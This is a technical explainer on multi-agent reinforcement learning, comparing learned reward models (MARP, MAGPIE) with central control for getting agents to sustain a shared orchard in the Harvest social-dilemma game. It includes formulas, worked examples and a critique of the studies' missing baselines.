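# Aligning many decentralised agents with a collective objective through learned reward models, compared with central control

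## The problem: separate learners and a goal for the group

Aligning decentralised agents with a collective objective means getting many agents that each act and learn on their own to produce an outcome that a designer wants from the group. The agents might be robots, routers in a communication network or players in a simulated economy. The desired outcome is a property of the group, such as the total yield of a shared orchard or how evenly the agents split it. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer gave an early statement of the problem in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They assumed little or no central control and a given number that rates the history of the whole system, and asked how to set each agent's reward so that the agents do not "work at cross-purposes". In a newer method, a neural network learns those rewards from judgments of how well the group did. The main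 alternative is central control, where one decision-maker picks every agent's action.

### Reinforcement learning with one agent

Both approaches usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. At each time step the agent receives an observation (a camera image, say), takes an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities over actions. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent looks for a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, usually with later rewards counting for less:

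$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is a little below 1. With the common choice of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now.

Often the agent sees only part of the state of the world. This partial observation makes memory valuable. Amato (2024) notes in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that uses only the current observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that also uses the history.

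### Several learners, and the Nash equilibrium

Several agents acting in the same world can be modelled as a Markov game. Agent $i$ has its own observation $o^i$ and policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$, but its reward $r^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$ and the next state both depend on the current state $s$ and the actions of all $N$ agents. The simplest way to train these agents is as independent learners, where each one runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. But Amato explains that because the others are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing, and training may never converge.

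If it does settle, a natural resting place is a Nash equilibrium: a set of policies from which no single agent gains by changing its own. This is a condition on each agent taken singly, and the group can do badly while it holds. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, sets up with these payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
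|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 1 point when both could have had 2 by cooperating. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which choices that benefit each individual leave the group worse off.

In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating and defecting are whole policies that play out over many steps. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test for whether a game qualifies. Agents must earn a higher reward when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, and higher than a cooperator earns when the rest exploit it. Defecting must also earn more than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when most of them do (greed), or in both cases. The Prisoner's Dilemma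 has both fear and greed, since defecting earns 1 rather than 0 against a defector and 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator.

### The Harvest game

Much of the work on this problem uses a game called Harvest, or Commons Harvest. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a model of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems. Agents walk around a two-dimensional grid and collect apples, each worth one point. Each agent sees 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and has eight actions: stepping in one of four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a "time-out beam". An agent hit by the beam is out of play for 25 steps. The beam doesn't directly change either agent's score, but the target can't collect apples while it is out, and the shooter spends time aiming.

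The dilemma comes from how apples grow back. At every step, an empty apple site refills with a probability that depends on $L$, the number of apples within distance 2 of it:

| Apples nearby ($L$) | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 |
| more than 4 | 0.1 |

A site in a full patch therefore refills in about 10 steps on average. With only one or two neighbouring apples left, it takes about 100, and a bare patch stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. An agent that eats the last apple in a patch gets its point immediately, while the benefit of leaving it may come much later and goes to whichever agent is nearby when the apples return. Perolat and colleagues add that an agent that understood this still could not change the outcome by restraining itself alone. The problem arises only when agents share the orchard. When the researchers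 trained a single agent there alone, it learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably.

Because individual scores say little about the state of a group, they also defined four collective measures, numbers computed from a whole episode:

- Efficiency is the total reward of all agents per time step.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. If they pick at a steady rate through all 1,000 steps it comes to about 500, and if they strip the orchard at a steady rate by step 200 it comes to about 100.
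- Peace is the average number of agents in play, that is, not in time-out.
- Equality uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. With $R^i$ for agent $i$'s total reward,

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_{i} R^i}$$

which is 1 when all agents earn the same and falls to $1/N$ when one agent takes everything.

### What the 2017 agents learned

Perolat and colleagues trained independent learners with a deep Q-network, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected itself. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents moved partly at random, the orchard stayed healthy, and efficiency was close to its peak. Then the agents became good at finding apples and depleted the orchard. At the low point, the apples ran out about halfway through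 an episode. The agents collected less than half as many per episode as they had when moving partly at random, and nearly every agent was worse off.

From about episode 1,500 the group recovered, and efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their starting levels, mostly because the agents had learned to shoot each other. Agents in time-out do not eat, which reduced the pressure on the trees, so peace fell steadily as the other measures rose. When the researchers disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable. Wu also interprets the result as exclusion of competitors rather than voluntary restraint.

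Some agents did show restraint, but in territory they controlled. In a run where only one of twelve agents could tag others, that agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the other eleven stripped most of the remaining map. Inequality was higher on maps with walled regions, where exclusion is easier. The researchers also estimated the returns to policies that tag and policies that don't, for every mix of the two. Late in training, tagging earned an agent more whatever the others did, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag, yet the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag. Even after the commons recovered, the average return was therefore lower than the same policies could have produced in a different mix.

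The recovery may not generalise far. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the collapse and recovery with a deep Q-network, apparently in a single run. When they switched to PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that is now more common, agents on the same one-point-per-apple reward stayed in the collapsed state however long they trained. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also treat as established that independent deep learners fail to cooperate in Harvest.

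The dilemma persists with smarter agents. Guo and colleagues put teams of five current language models into a variant of Harvest with hidden rules about apple colours and ripeness, and let them replay the same map five times, keeping notes in between. None of the eight models tested kept the orchard alive for a full 400-step trial. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 did best because they worked out that they should wait for regrowth, but their orchards lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents had concluded that holding back was not worthwhile. One agent, whose rivals were copies of the same model, wrote, "Saving apples for regrowth rarely pays; eat the good ones before rivals do". A single Opus agent in a mixed team also gave up on restraint, and the orchard died as quickly as it did with the weaker models. The ranking is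 rough because there were only three sampled maps per model, but the failure was consistent across models.

### Why reward models came in

If one point per apple is the wrong reward, the designer could try to write a better one. This is hard, and the difficulty was familiar from single agents well before anyone applied reward models to groups. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward must be a function of the robot's sensors, but it is not clear which function. A simple approximation often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Yet a person watching the robot can easily tell a good attempt from a bad one.

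Their solution was a reward model, a function (usually a neural network) that learns from judgments to predict how good behaviour is. Three processes run in parallel.

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the rewards that the model predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, one or two seconds each, and marks which is better. Each such record is a comparison label.
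3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model to fit the labels collected so far.

The link between labels and rewards is a formula that treats a preference as a noisy sign of a higher total. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, the model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

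Training moves these probabilities towards the choices people made. It infers a number for each action from their comparisons, so people never have to assign one themselves.

In the best-known demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 pieces of feedback (DeepMind, 2017), which took about an hour of a person's time. *Learning from human preferences*, OpenAI's blog post on the same work, reports that the researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. The time saved is modest, but more importantly, the person giving feedback doesn't need to know how to express a backflip in joint angles.

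Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this into a research programme. They separated learning what to achieve, through a reward model, from learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning. The programme depends on their stated assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They note an exception for tasks whose outcome is only a yes or a no, where checking the answer may be no easier than finding it. They considered only one agent and one user, and set aside the questions of whose preferences should count and how to combine them.

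Harvest fits the assumption, although measuring how well the group did doesn't require a neural network, since the four collective measures are short formulas. It is hard to write the reward for one agent at one step, given what it sees through its window. With a single agent, the learning algorithm has to work out which past action deserves credit for a good result, and with a group it also has to work out which agent's action that was.

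### Four places where a system can be central

"Central" and "decentralised" can describe four things about a system: who judges outcomes, who issues rewards, how the policies are trained, and who chooses actions. The usual classification in multi-agent learning covers only training and action. Amato distinguishes systems that are central in both, decentralised in both, or central in training only. In the last kind, a critic (a network that estimates how well the agents are doing) can use the whole state and everyone's actions during training, but the finished policies act on local observations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach for cooperative agents. "Cooperative" here means that all agents share one reward, so the questions of who judges outcomes and who issues rewards are settled before training begins.

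| System | Who judges outcomes | Who issues rewards | How policies train | Who chooses actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in 2017 | nobody | the game, one point per apple to whoever eats it | separately | each agent |
| Shared reward model with separate learners | one judge of the whole episode | one model for everyone | separately | each agent |
| Central training, decentralised action | settled in advance | one team reward | together | each agent |
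| Central controller | settled in advance | one team reward | together | the controller |

The second row describes the system that Caftory and colleagues built. A central judge ranks whole episodes by a collective measure, and a central reward model issues every agent's rewards. Training and acting are decentralised, with each agent training its own policy and acting on its own observations.

Such a system works only if the group does well by the collective objective when each agent does well by its learned reward. With a single agent this is nearly guaranteed by construction, provided the reward model is right. With many agents, each may do only as well as it can given what the others do, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma this earns each player half of what mutual cooperation would. Changing the rewards can change the equilibrium, however. If each player receives the sum of both payoffs, cooperating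 earns 4 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector, while defecting earns 3 and 2, so both players cooperate without anyone controlling their actions. Harvest has no payoff table from which to calculate such sums, so the reward model has to be right about the group. Its predictions also have to work as aligned rewards, meaning that one agent acting alone can raise its reward only through changes that also raise the collective measure.

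## Learning one reward function from judgments of the whole group

For several years, researchers got independent learners to cooperate in Harvest by writing the social part of the reward themselves. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised an agent for earning less than the others, as a simple model of envy, and for earning more, as a model of guilt. A greedy agent pulls ahead of its neighbours well before the orchard dies, so the guilt penalty applies while there are still apples to save, which they call an "early warning system". Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for having a causal influence on what other agents did next. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019)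 contains a hand-written score for how sustainable it is to take a particular apple. The score is the number of apples within distance 2 of it, capped at 3, which puts something close to the game's own regrowth rule into the reward.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) combines altruism and fairness terms. In Harvest, its agents' total reward rose slowly throughout training, while the two comparison methods peaked early and then settled well below their peaks.

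All of these rewards are based on a guess about which individual behaviour makes a group do well. Caftory and colleagues object that such guesses are tied to one environment and one objective, so a designer who wants peace instead of equality has to redesign the reward and rebalance its terms. In their alternative, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), the designer supplies only a score for the whole episode, and a neural network has to learn what to reward each agent for at each step.

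### The training loop

MARP repeats five steps.

1. Five agents play an episode of Harvest. Each agent $i$ draws its actions from its own policy $\pi_i$, using only its own observations.
2. A formula computes a collective measure from the complete episode. The episode goes into a buffer that holds up to 5,000 of them.
3. The program draws pairs of episodes from the buffer and records which one scored higher. These are the comparison labels. Exact ties are rare, and the program discards them.
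4. A single reward model $\hat r_\theta$, shared by all agents, adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to fit the labels. This starts after 50 warm-up episodes and happens every 1,000 environment steps, in 50 small updates of 64 pairs each.
5. Each agent adjusts its policy to increase the rewards that the model predicts for it, $\hat r_\theta(o^i_t, a^i_t)$.

The reward model is a small neural network. Convolutional layers process the image of what the agent can see, and a few more layers combine the result with the agent's action to output a single number. The network has no memory of earlier steps and no access to what the other agents see or have collected. Each agent's reward is therefore an estimate of its own share, based only on its current observation and action.

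For the last step, Caftory and colleagues use independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation, run separately for each agent). Each agent has a second network that estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO makes an action more probable if it turns out better than this estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. Changing an action's probability by more than about 20% in one round does not improve PPO's objective any further, which keeps a few lucky steps from drastically changing the whole policy. After two passes over the latest 512 steps, the algorithm discards the data and collects more.

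This method changes only the agents' rewards and leaves the game itself as it was, whereas in the AI Economist, a related system, a learning planner sets taxes. A good reward model also gives agents an immediate signal about later consequences. If the model predicts a low reward for eating a lone apple at the moment an agent does so, the agent can learn restraint from that signal, much as it would from a guilt penalty, but without anyone having to devise one.

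### Scoring an episode

The score is one of the four collective measures from 2017 or a product of two of them. Efficiency and equality are the same as before. The exact forms of the other two need some care. Take an episode of $T$ steps with $N$ agents. Let $t^i$ be the average step at which agent $i$ collects its apples, and $I^i_t$ a marker that is 1 when agent $i$ is in time-out at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Then sustainability $S$ and peace $P$ are

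$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i \qquad\qquad P = 1 - \frac{1}{NT}\sum_i\sum_t I^i_t$$

Perolat and colleagues' original peace formula divided by $T$, so five agents who never shot each other scored 5, while here they score 1. This change of scale doesn't affect which of two episodes wins. If eight shots each put an agent out for 25 steps in a 1,000-step episode, the five agents lose 200 of their 5,000 agent-steps and $P$ is 0.96.

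The sustainability formula gives every agent equal weight, however many apples it harvests, and this affects the ranking. If one agent takes 99 apples at around step 100 and another takes a single apple at step 900, their average harvest time is about step 500. Two agents who picked steadily through the whole episode would get the same score, although in the first case 99% of the harvest happened near the start.

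Efficiency also doesn't measure how evenly rewards are distributed. Jaques and colleagues found Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, and the group's total rose because one fewer agent was exploiting the orchard. They discarded those runs and, as an alternative, multiplied the total by an index of equality. More recently, Mohamed and colleagues found that the learners with the highest total in their version of the game collected 657 apples, of which about 560 went to one agent. Another method produced only 416, but the agents collected similar amounts.

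Caftory and colleagues also multiply measures when they want two things at once, such as efficiency and equality. Suppose five agents collect 100 apples, and one takes 60 while the others take 10 each. Equality is then 0.6, and the product is the same as for 60 apples shared equally, so an episode with 70 equally shared apples would rank higher. Choosing a product therefore sets how much yield is traded for equality, and the designer should check that this trade-off is the intended one.

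### From comparison labels to rewards

MARP links labels to rewards with the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used for a single agent. It is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. If $s_x$ and $s_y$ are the sums of the predicted rewards in two sequences $x$ and $y$, the predicted probability that $x$ wins depends only on the gap between them:

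$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_x - s_y)}}$$

If two sequences have equal reward sums, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scoring sequence to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Because only the difference between the sums matters, adding the same constant to the reward for every step doesn't change the probabilities, as long as the sequences have equal length.

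Training makes the actual winners more probable by minimising a weighted loss. With $\mu = 1$ if $x$ won and 0 if $y$ did,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \delta'_{xy}\,\Big[\mu \log P(x \succ y) + (1-\mu)\log\big(1 - P(x \succ y)\big)\Big]$$

The weight $\delta'_{xy}$ depends on the gap between the two scores. The program standardises the gaps and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to 1. Caftory and colleagues describe the resulting weights as proportional to the gap, but they grow exponentially with it. A pair whose gap is one standard deviation above average gets 2.7 times the weight of an average pair, and a pair two standard deviations above gets 7.4 times. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs with large gaps, such as a healthy orchard and a stripped one.

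A small case shows how the credit reaches individual actions. Suppose that three agents play two episodes of ten steps each, and divide the apples they eat into those with other apples nearby and those standing alone:

| | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples with neighbours | 4 | 9 | +5 |
| Lone apples | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Efficiency | 0.7 | 0.9 | |

Episode 2 wins. Let the untrained model predict a reward of 0.2 for eating any apple, and fix the reward at 0 for every step without one. The two sums are 1.4 and 1.8, so the model gives episode 2 a 60% chance of winning. One training step moves the value of each kind of event by

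$$\text{learning rate} \times (1 - 0.60) \times \text{difference in count}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight of 1, the value of an apple with neighbours rises from 0.2 to 0.40, while the value of a lone apple falls to 0.08. The sums become about 1.84 and 3.61, and the model gives the right answer with 85% confidence. The model had no information about regrowth. The value of a lone apple fell because lone apples were more common in the episode that lost.

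This is also the weak point, because anything that happens more often in winning episodes gains value, whether or not it helped. If the agents in episode 2 had also turned left a lot, turning left would have gained value too, until other comparisons corrected it. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that most methods based on Bradley–Terry don't address credit within a trajectory, and proposes weighting the steps in the sum. Longer episodes make the problem worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also compares full trajectories, and attributes some of the noise in its results to this. Christiano and colleagues found that the model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. MARP can't use clips of one or two seconds, as they did, because an orchard that is going to collapse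 at step 500 may look excellent at step 50.

### One label for the episode, or one for every agent

Caftory and colleagues tried two ways of using a label. In Joint-Episode training, $s_x$ is the sum over all agents' trajectories in the episode, as in the example above. In Local-Trajectory training, each comparison is between two single-agent trajectories, one from each episode, and the trajectory from the better episode counts as the winner whatever that agent did. Once trained, the model in both variants takes one agent's observation and action and outputs one reward.

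To see the difference, divide the apples from the example among the three agents:

| Agent | Episode 1 | Episode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 with neighbours, 1 lone | 5 with neighbours |
| B | 1 with neighbours, 2 lone | 3 with neighbours |
| C | 2 with neighbours | 1 with neighbours |

Comparing A with A and B with B trains the model correctly. Comparing C with C does not, because C ate two well-stocked apples in the episode that lost and only one in the episode that won. The model therefore lowers the value of the kind of harvesting it should encourage. The label applies to the whole group, so it doesn't show that C behaved well in the losing episode while the other agents behaved badly.

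The three sets of differences still add up to +5 and −3. If the model is about equally unsure of all three comparisons, Local-Trajectory training therefore pushes it in the same direction on average, with more noise but also more comparisons per label. Caftory and colleagues call the signal coarse and potentially noisy, but argue that this does less harm in their setting because agents that share a reward model tend to learn similar policies. It would probably do more harm in a group with specialised roles, where a guard and a harvester would receive the same label for very different behaviour. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026), a paper about groups of language models, gives a more pessimistic view of the whole approach. It describes credit assignment to individual agents and turns as inherently difficult, and the resulting reward estimates as often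 inaccurate.

### What happened in Harvest

The evidence comes from Harvest alone, with five identical agents and five runs per condition. Caftory and colleagues say that PPO agents rewarded for their own apples collapsed across hyperparameter settings, but they don't plot this result. When efficiency was the collective measure, agents trained by either variant of MARP escaped the tragedy of the commons and settled into stable cooperation. Neither variant was consistently better.

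Caftory and colleagues examined the rewards that the Joint-Episode model predicted when the agent ate nothing, ate an apple with no neighbouring apples, or ate an apple with all four surrounding apples present. The predictions differed significantly between these situations ($p < 0.001$), and the differences changed over training. The model came to predict lower rewards for eating lone apples than for eating apples surrounded by others. It learned from whole-episode scores alone the same ordering that had been built by hand into the neighbour-counting score from 2019.

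The Local-Trajectory model showed no such effect. Its predictions changed during training but did not differ significantly between the three situations, one of which was eating nothing. The test was slightly different, since for this variant the researchers looked at apples anywhere in the agent's window rather than in the four adjacent squares. Five runs may also be too few to reveal a small difference. Oddly, agents trained on these rewards did as well as the others, even though the model did not visibly penalise eating lone apples. The penalty may therefore not be what preserved the orchard in the Joint-Episode runs either.

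The experiment leaves open a mundane explanation. In 2017, the orchard stayed healthy until the agents became good at finding apples. An agent whose reward hardly depends on eating has little reason to race for apples, so it might leave the orchard healthy simply because it makes little effort to collect them. Training a reward model on shuffled labels would test this, but Caftory and colleagues report no such control.

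Indifference can't be the whole explanation, though, because the agents' behaviour changed when the labels did. Under efficiency alone, equality declined steadily in the Local-Trajectory runs. When the researchers switched the collective measure to efficiency times equality, the tragedy worsened at first, but both variants ended up with high equality. With every other pair of measures they tried, adding the second measure also raised it without reducing efficiency. The researchers kept the architecture and settings the same throughout, but had to train a new reward model for each new objective.

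How the model produced equality is less clear than how it produced peace. Firing the beam is an action in the agent's own record, so the model can assign it a lower value. Caftory and colleagues do find higher predicted rewards for non-violent actions when peace is part of the objective. But equality depends on how much each agent has collected compared with the others, and the network has no input for that. They conclude that the model learned a group-level notion of equality despite seeing one agent at a time. It could also have learned something simpler that tends to go along with equality, such as a preference for spreading out. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* also found high equality in Harvest under all the methods it tested. However, equality declined here when efficiency was the only objective, which suggests that there was a problem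 for the learned reward to correct.

### The missing baseline

The central comparison in the paper changes two things at once. The PPO agents got their own apples as a reward, while the MARP agents got predictions of a reward model that had been fitted to a collective measure. Laid out as a grid, the experiment has two empty cells:

| | Objective: own apples | Objective: collective measure |
|---|---|---|
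| **Agents receive the number itself** | stays in the tragedy | not run |
| **Agents receive a learned prediction** | not run | leaves the tragedy |

The cell at the top right matters most. If agents rewarded directly by the collective measure also escape the tragedy, then the change of objective explains the result and the reward model was unnecessary for it. The appendix doesn't test this, because its deep Q-network agents were also rewarded for their own apples. Christiano and colleagues included the equivalent baseline in 2017. They trained agents on the true reward and found that agents trained on a reward model fitted to 700 human labels nearly matched them on simulated robotics tasks. That comparison shows how much performance is lost by learning the reward, which MARP's design doesn't measure.

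Experiments in *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggest what would have happened. Agents were trained with independent PPO in an open version of Harvest. Their mean return was 67 when each agent was rewarded for its own apples, and 420 when every agent was rewarded for the group's total. The experiments did not use a reward model.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, came closer to MARP's setting, because their agents had separate policies and had already destroyed the orchard before the researchers changed the rewards. They started with one agent in another version of Harvest and added more one at a time, rewarding each for its own apples. In all five runs, groups of two to four kept the orchard healthy, while groups of five to seven destroyed it. The researchers then made the selfish agents exchange a share of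 their rewards. As they increased that share in stages, the yield recovered.

This also casts doubt on Caftory and colleagues' explanation for the failure of plain PPO. They suggest that because PPO learns only from fresh data, a group that has collapsed sees only stripped orchards and can't recover, whereas MARP's buffer still contains episodes from before the collapse. The buffer may well help, but Willis and colleagues' agents also used PPO without such a buffer, and they recovered once their rewards changed. The maps, episode lengths and observation windows differ between all these experiments, so none of them can replace the missing experiment. They do make it likely that rewarding agents with the group's total would have been enough for efficiency.

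The case for a learned reward is stronger for equality and sustainability. Efficiency is a sum over steps, so the game can reward it as agents collect apples, but the other two measures are known only when the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward at step 1,000 counts for about 0.00004 of its value at step 1, so an agent rewarded only at the end would get almost no learning signal for its early steps, when the orchard is easiest to save. A model that spreads the final score over the steps could help a lot. Caftory and colleagues already have results for these measures, so running the same agents with the score given only at the end would show how much the model helps.

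Caftory and colleagues present MARP as a proof of concept and don't claim that the model divides credit correctly among steps. They acknowledge that judging whole episodes makes it hard to credit short or rare actions with large effects, and that their judge is far easier to learn from than people are. The judge is a formula, so its labels are consistent and take no human effort. One round of reward-model training draws 3,200 pairs from the roughly 12.5 million possible in a full buffer of 5,000 episodes. Christiano and colleagues had to assume that their human raters answered at random 10% of the time, but MARP's loss has no such allowance. The loss also uses weights $\delta'$ that depend on the size of the gap between two scores, which a person doesn't provide by saying only that one orchard did better than another.

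## Who judges, and what the judgments must cover

A formula can instantly rank two episodes of a thousand steps each, but a person would have to follow five agents through both and weigh one agent's good work against another's mistakes. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, argue that this overloads human judges and makes their labels unreliable. They also object to methods that compare two agents' contributions to the same episode, because the comparison makes little sense when the agents have different jobs. In their alternative, MAGPIE (Multi-Agent Preference-Integrated Learning), each agent has its own judge, who assesses only that agent's behaviour.

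### One judge for each agent

MAGPIE repeats these steps:

1. The agents act, and a buffer stores what happened.
2. Every 500 iterations, the program draws 300 pairs of short segments for each agent, between 3 and 20 steps long depending on the experiment. Agent $i$'s judge marks the segment in which agent $i$ did better.
3. Each agent's reward model $\hat r^i$ adjusts to fit that judge's labels, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as MARP.
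4. The program adds up the models' predictions to get a team reward, and recalculates the reward for every step in the buffer:

$$\hat r(s, A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat r^i(s, A)$$

5. QMIX, a standard algorithm for central training with decentralised action, improves the policies using this team reward.

QMIX estimates the value of each agent's possible actions and combines these estimates into a team value that never falls when one of them rises. Each agent can therefore pick the action with its highest estimated value, and together these choices maximise the estimated team value. So in MAGPIE each agent judges its own actions, but training is central and all agents receive the same central reward.

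Each reward model takes the full state $s$ and the joint action $A$ of all agents as input, whereas MARP's model takes only one agent's observation and action. With the full input, a model can learn how the value of an agent's position depends on where its teammates are. In a task where agents must spread out over several landmarks, each agent's predicted reward was highest near landmarks that no other agent occupied.

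The judges can conflict with the team reward. Agent $i$'s judge may prefer segment $\sigma_1$ while the summed models predict a higher team total $\hat R$ for segment $\sigma_0$. For such cases, Mu and colleagues add a regulariser, an extra penalty in the loss of agent $i$'s reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}^i_{\text{reg}} = \max\big(0,\ \hat R(\sigma_0) - \hat R(\sigma_1)\big) \quad \text{when judge } i \text{ prefers } \sigma_1$$

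This term has a weight of 0.02. If the predicted team totals are 5 for $\sigma_0$ and 3 for $\sigma_1$, the penalty is 2 and adds 0.04 to the loss. Training lowers the penalty by changing the predicted rewards until the team total agrees with the judge, even if the judge is wrong about what is good for the team. If a judge in Harvest favoured its agent stripping a patch, the regulariser would push the team reward to favour this too. Only the other agents' judges could counteract this, and only if they detected the damage.

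### What the judges have to know already

Mu and colleagues prove that local judgments can lead to a Nash equilibrium. Their proof uses an idealised procedure that changes one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed, and keeps the change if that agent's judge prefers the result. It stops when no judge approves of any further change. The key assumption is that a judge prefers the new behaviour exactly when it raises the team's expected return $J$:

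$$\sigma' \succ^i \sigma \iff J(\pi^{i\prime}, \pi^{-i}) > J(\pi^i, \pi^{-i})$$

Here $\pi^{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. The procedure keeps only changes that raise $J$. Since there are finitely many policies, it eventually stops, and at that point no agent can raise the team's return by changing only its own policy.

This is hill climbing, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. Suppose a team of two agents scores 10 if both go left, 5 if both go right and 0 if they split up. If they start on the right, they will stay there, because either agent switching alone would reduce the score to 0. The team then scores half of what it could, even though both judges are correct about every change they evaluate.

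The assumption about judges is also very demanding. In Harvest, an agent's judge would have to prefer the segment in which the agent walks past a lone apple, which requires knowing how apples grow back and what the other agents will do with those left unpicked. MARP's reward model had to learn something like this from the group's scores, while MAGPIE assumes that the judges already know it. The judges, rather than the learning algorithm, must therefore work out how one agent's behaviour serves the group. They must also allow for luck, since a better policy can have a bad run. Longer segments help only partly, because discounting gives the most weight to the early steps.

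Adding up the models creates another difficulty, because the labels don't show by how much one segment beat another. If one agent's rewards reproduce all the choices of a perfectly consistent judge, so do the same rewards multiplied by ten, but the multiplied rewards would outweigh the other agents' rewards in the sum. Mu and colleagues also assume that when an agent's own reward rises, the others together lose less than it gains. Whether this holds depends on the relative scales of the rewards, which consistent labels do not determine.

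For imperfect reward models, they prove a bound that treats the scale as common to all agents. If each model's error is at most $\epsilon_r$ at every step, no agent can gain more than

$$\frac{2n\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}$$

by changing its policy alone. With five agents, an error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, this comes to 10. For comparison, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The bound grows with the number of agents because each of them optimises a sum that contains everyone's errors.

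### Rules in place of judges

Mu and colleagues used hand-written rules as the judges in their experiments, which covered three small cooperative tasks from a standard benchmark. In one, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. In another, a speaker that can't move has to tell a listener which landmark to visit. In the third, two agents have to reach their landmarks by sharing information. They compared the results with those of QMIX trained on each task's built-in reward.

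Over five runs, MAGPIE's returns were close to this yardstick in all three tasks, though it learned a little more slowly and finished slightly lower in the landmark-covering task. Its returns also stayed close in that task with groups of three to six agents. Mu and colleagues show the returns only as curves. MAGPIE needed little extra computation, with 15.44 hours of training against 15.38 in the landmark-covering task. The number of labels would be a bigger problem with human judges, because three agents need 900 labels in each round, about as many as the whole backflip demonstration used.

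They also simulated a mobile phone production line with three agents, which control component mounting, assembly and testing. At each of 250 steps, each agent chooses a low, medium or high speed for its stage. Phones arrive at random and wait in buffers of limited size. The team reward is

$$0.5 \times \text{phones finished} - 1.0 \times \text{overflow} - 0.02 \times \text{energy used}$$

If 10 phones are finished, 2 overflow a buffer and the machines use 50 units of energy, the reward is $5 - 2 - 1 = 2$. MAGPIE again did about as well as QMIX whether the segments were 5, 10 or 20 steps long, though the longer segments sped up learning slightly.

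The rules make these results less impressive. The rule for the mounting agent covers its own throughput, the completion rate of the whole line, overflows at its own station and the next one, and energy costs. These are largely the terms of the team reward, divided up by stage, so whoever wrote the three rules had already worked out what each agent should do for the team. The experiment shows that reward models can recover such scores from comparisons without losing much, but not that people could judge one agent's contribution this well, or that MAGPIE saves the work of designing a reward. The good rules may also explain why removing the regulariser had little effect beyond slight instability late in training. Mu and colleagues say that their judges already consider the team, so conflicts are rare.

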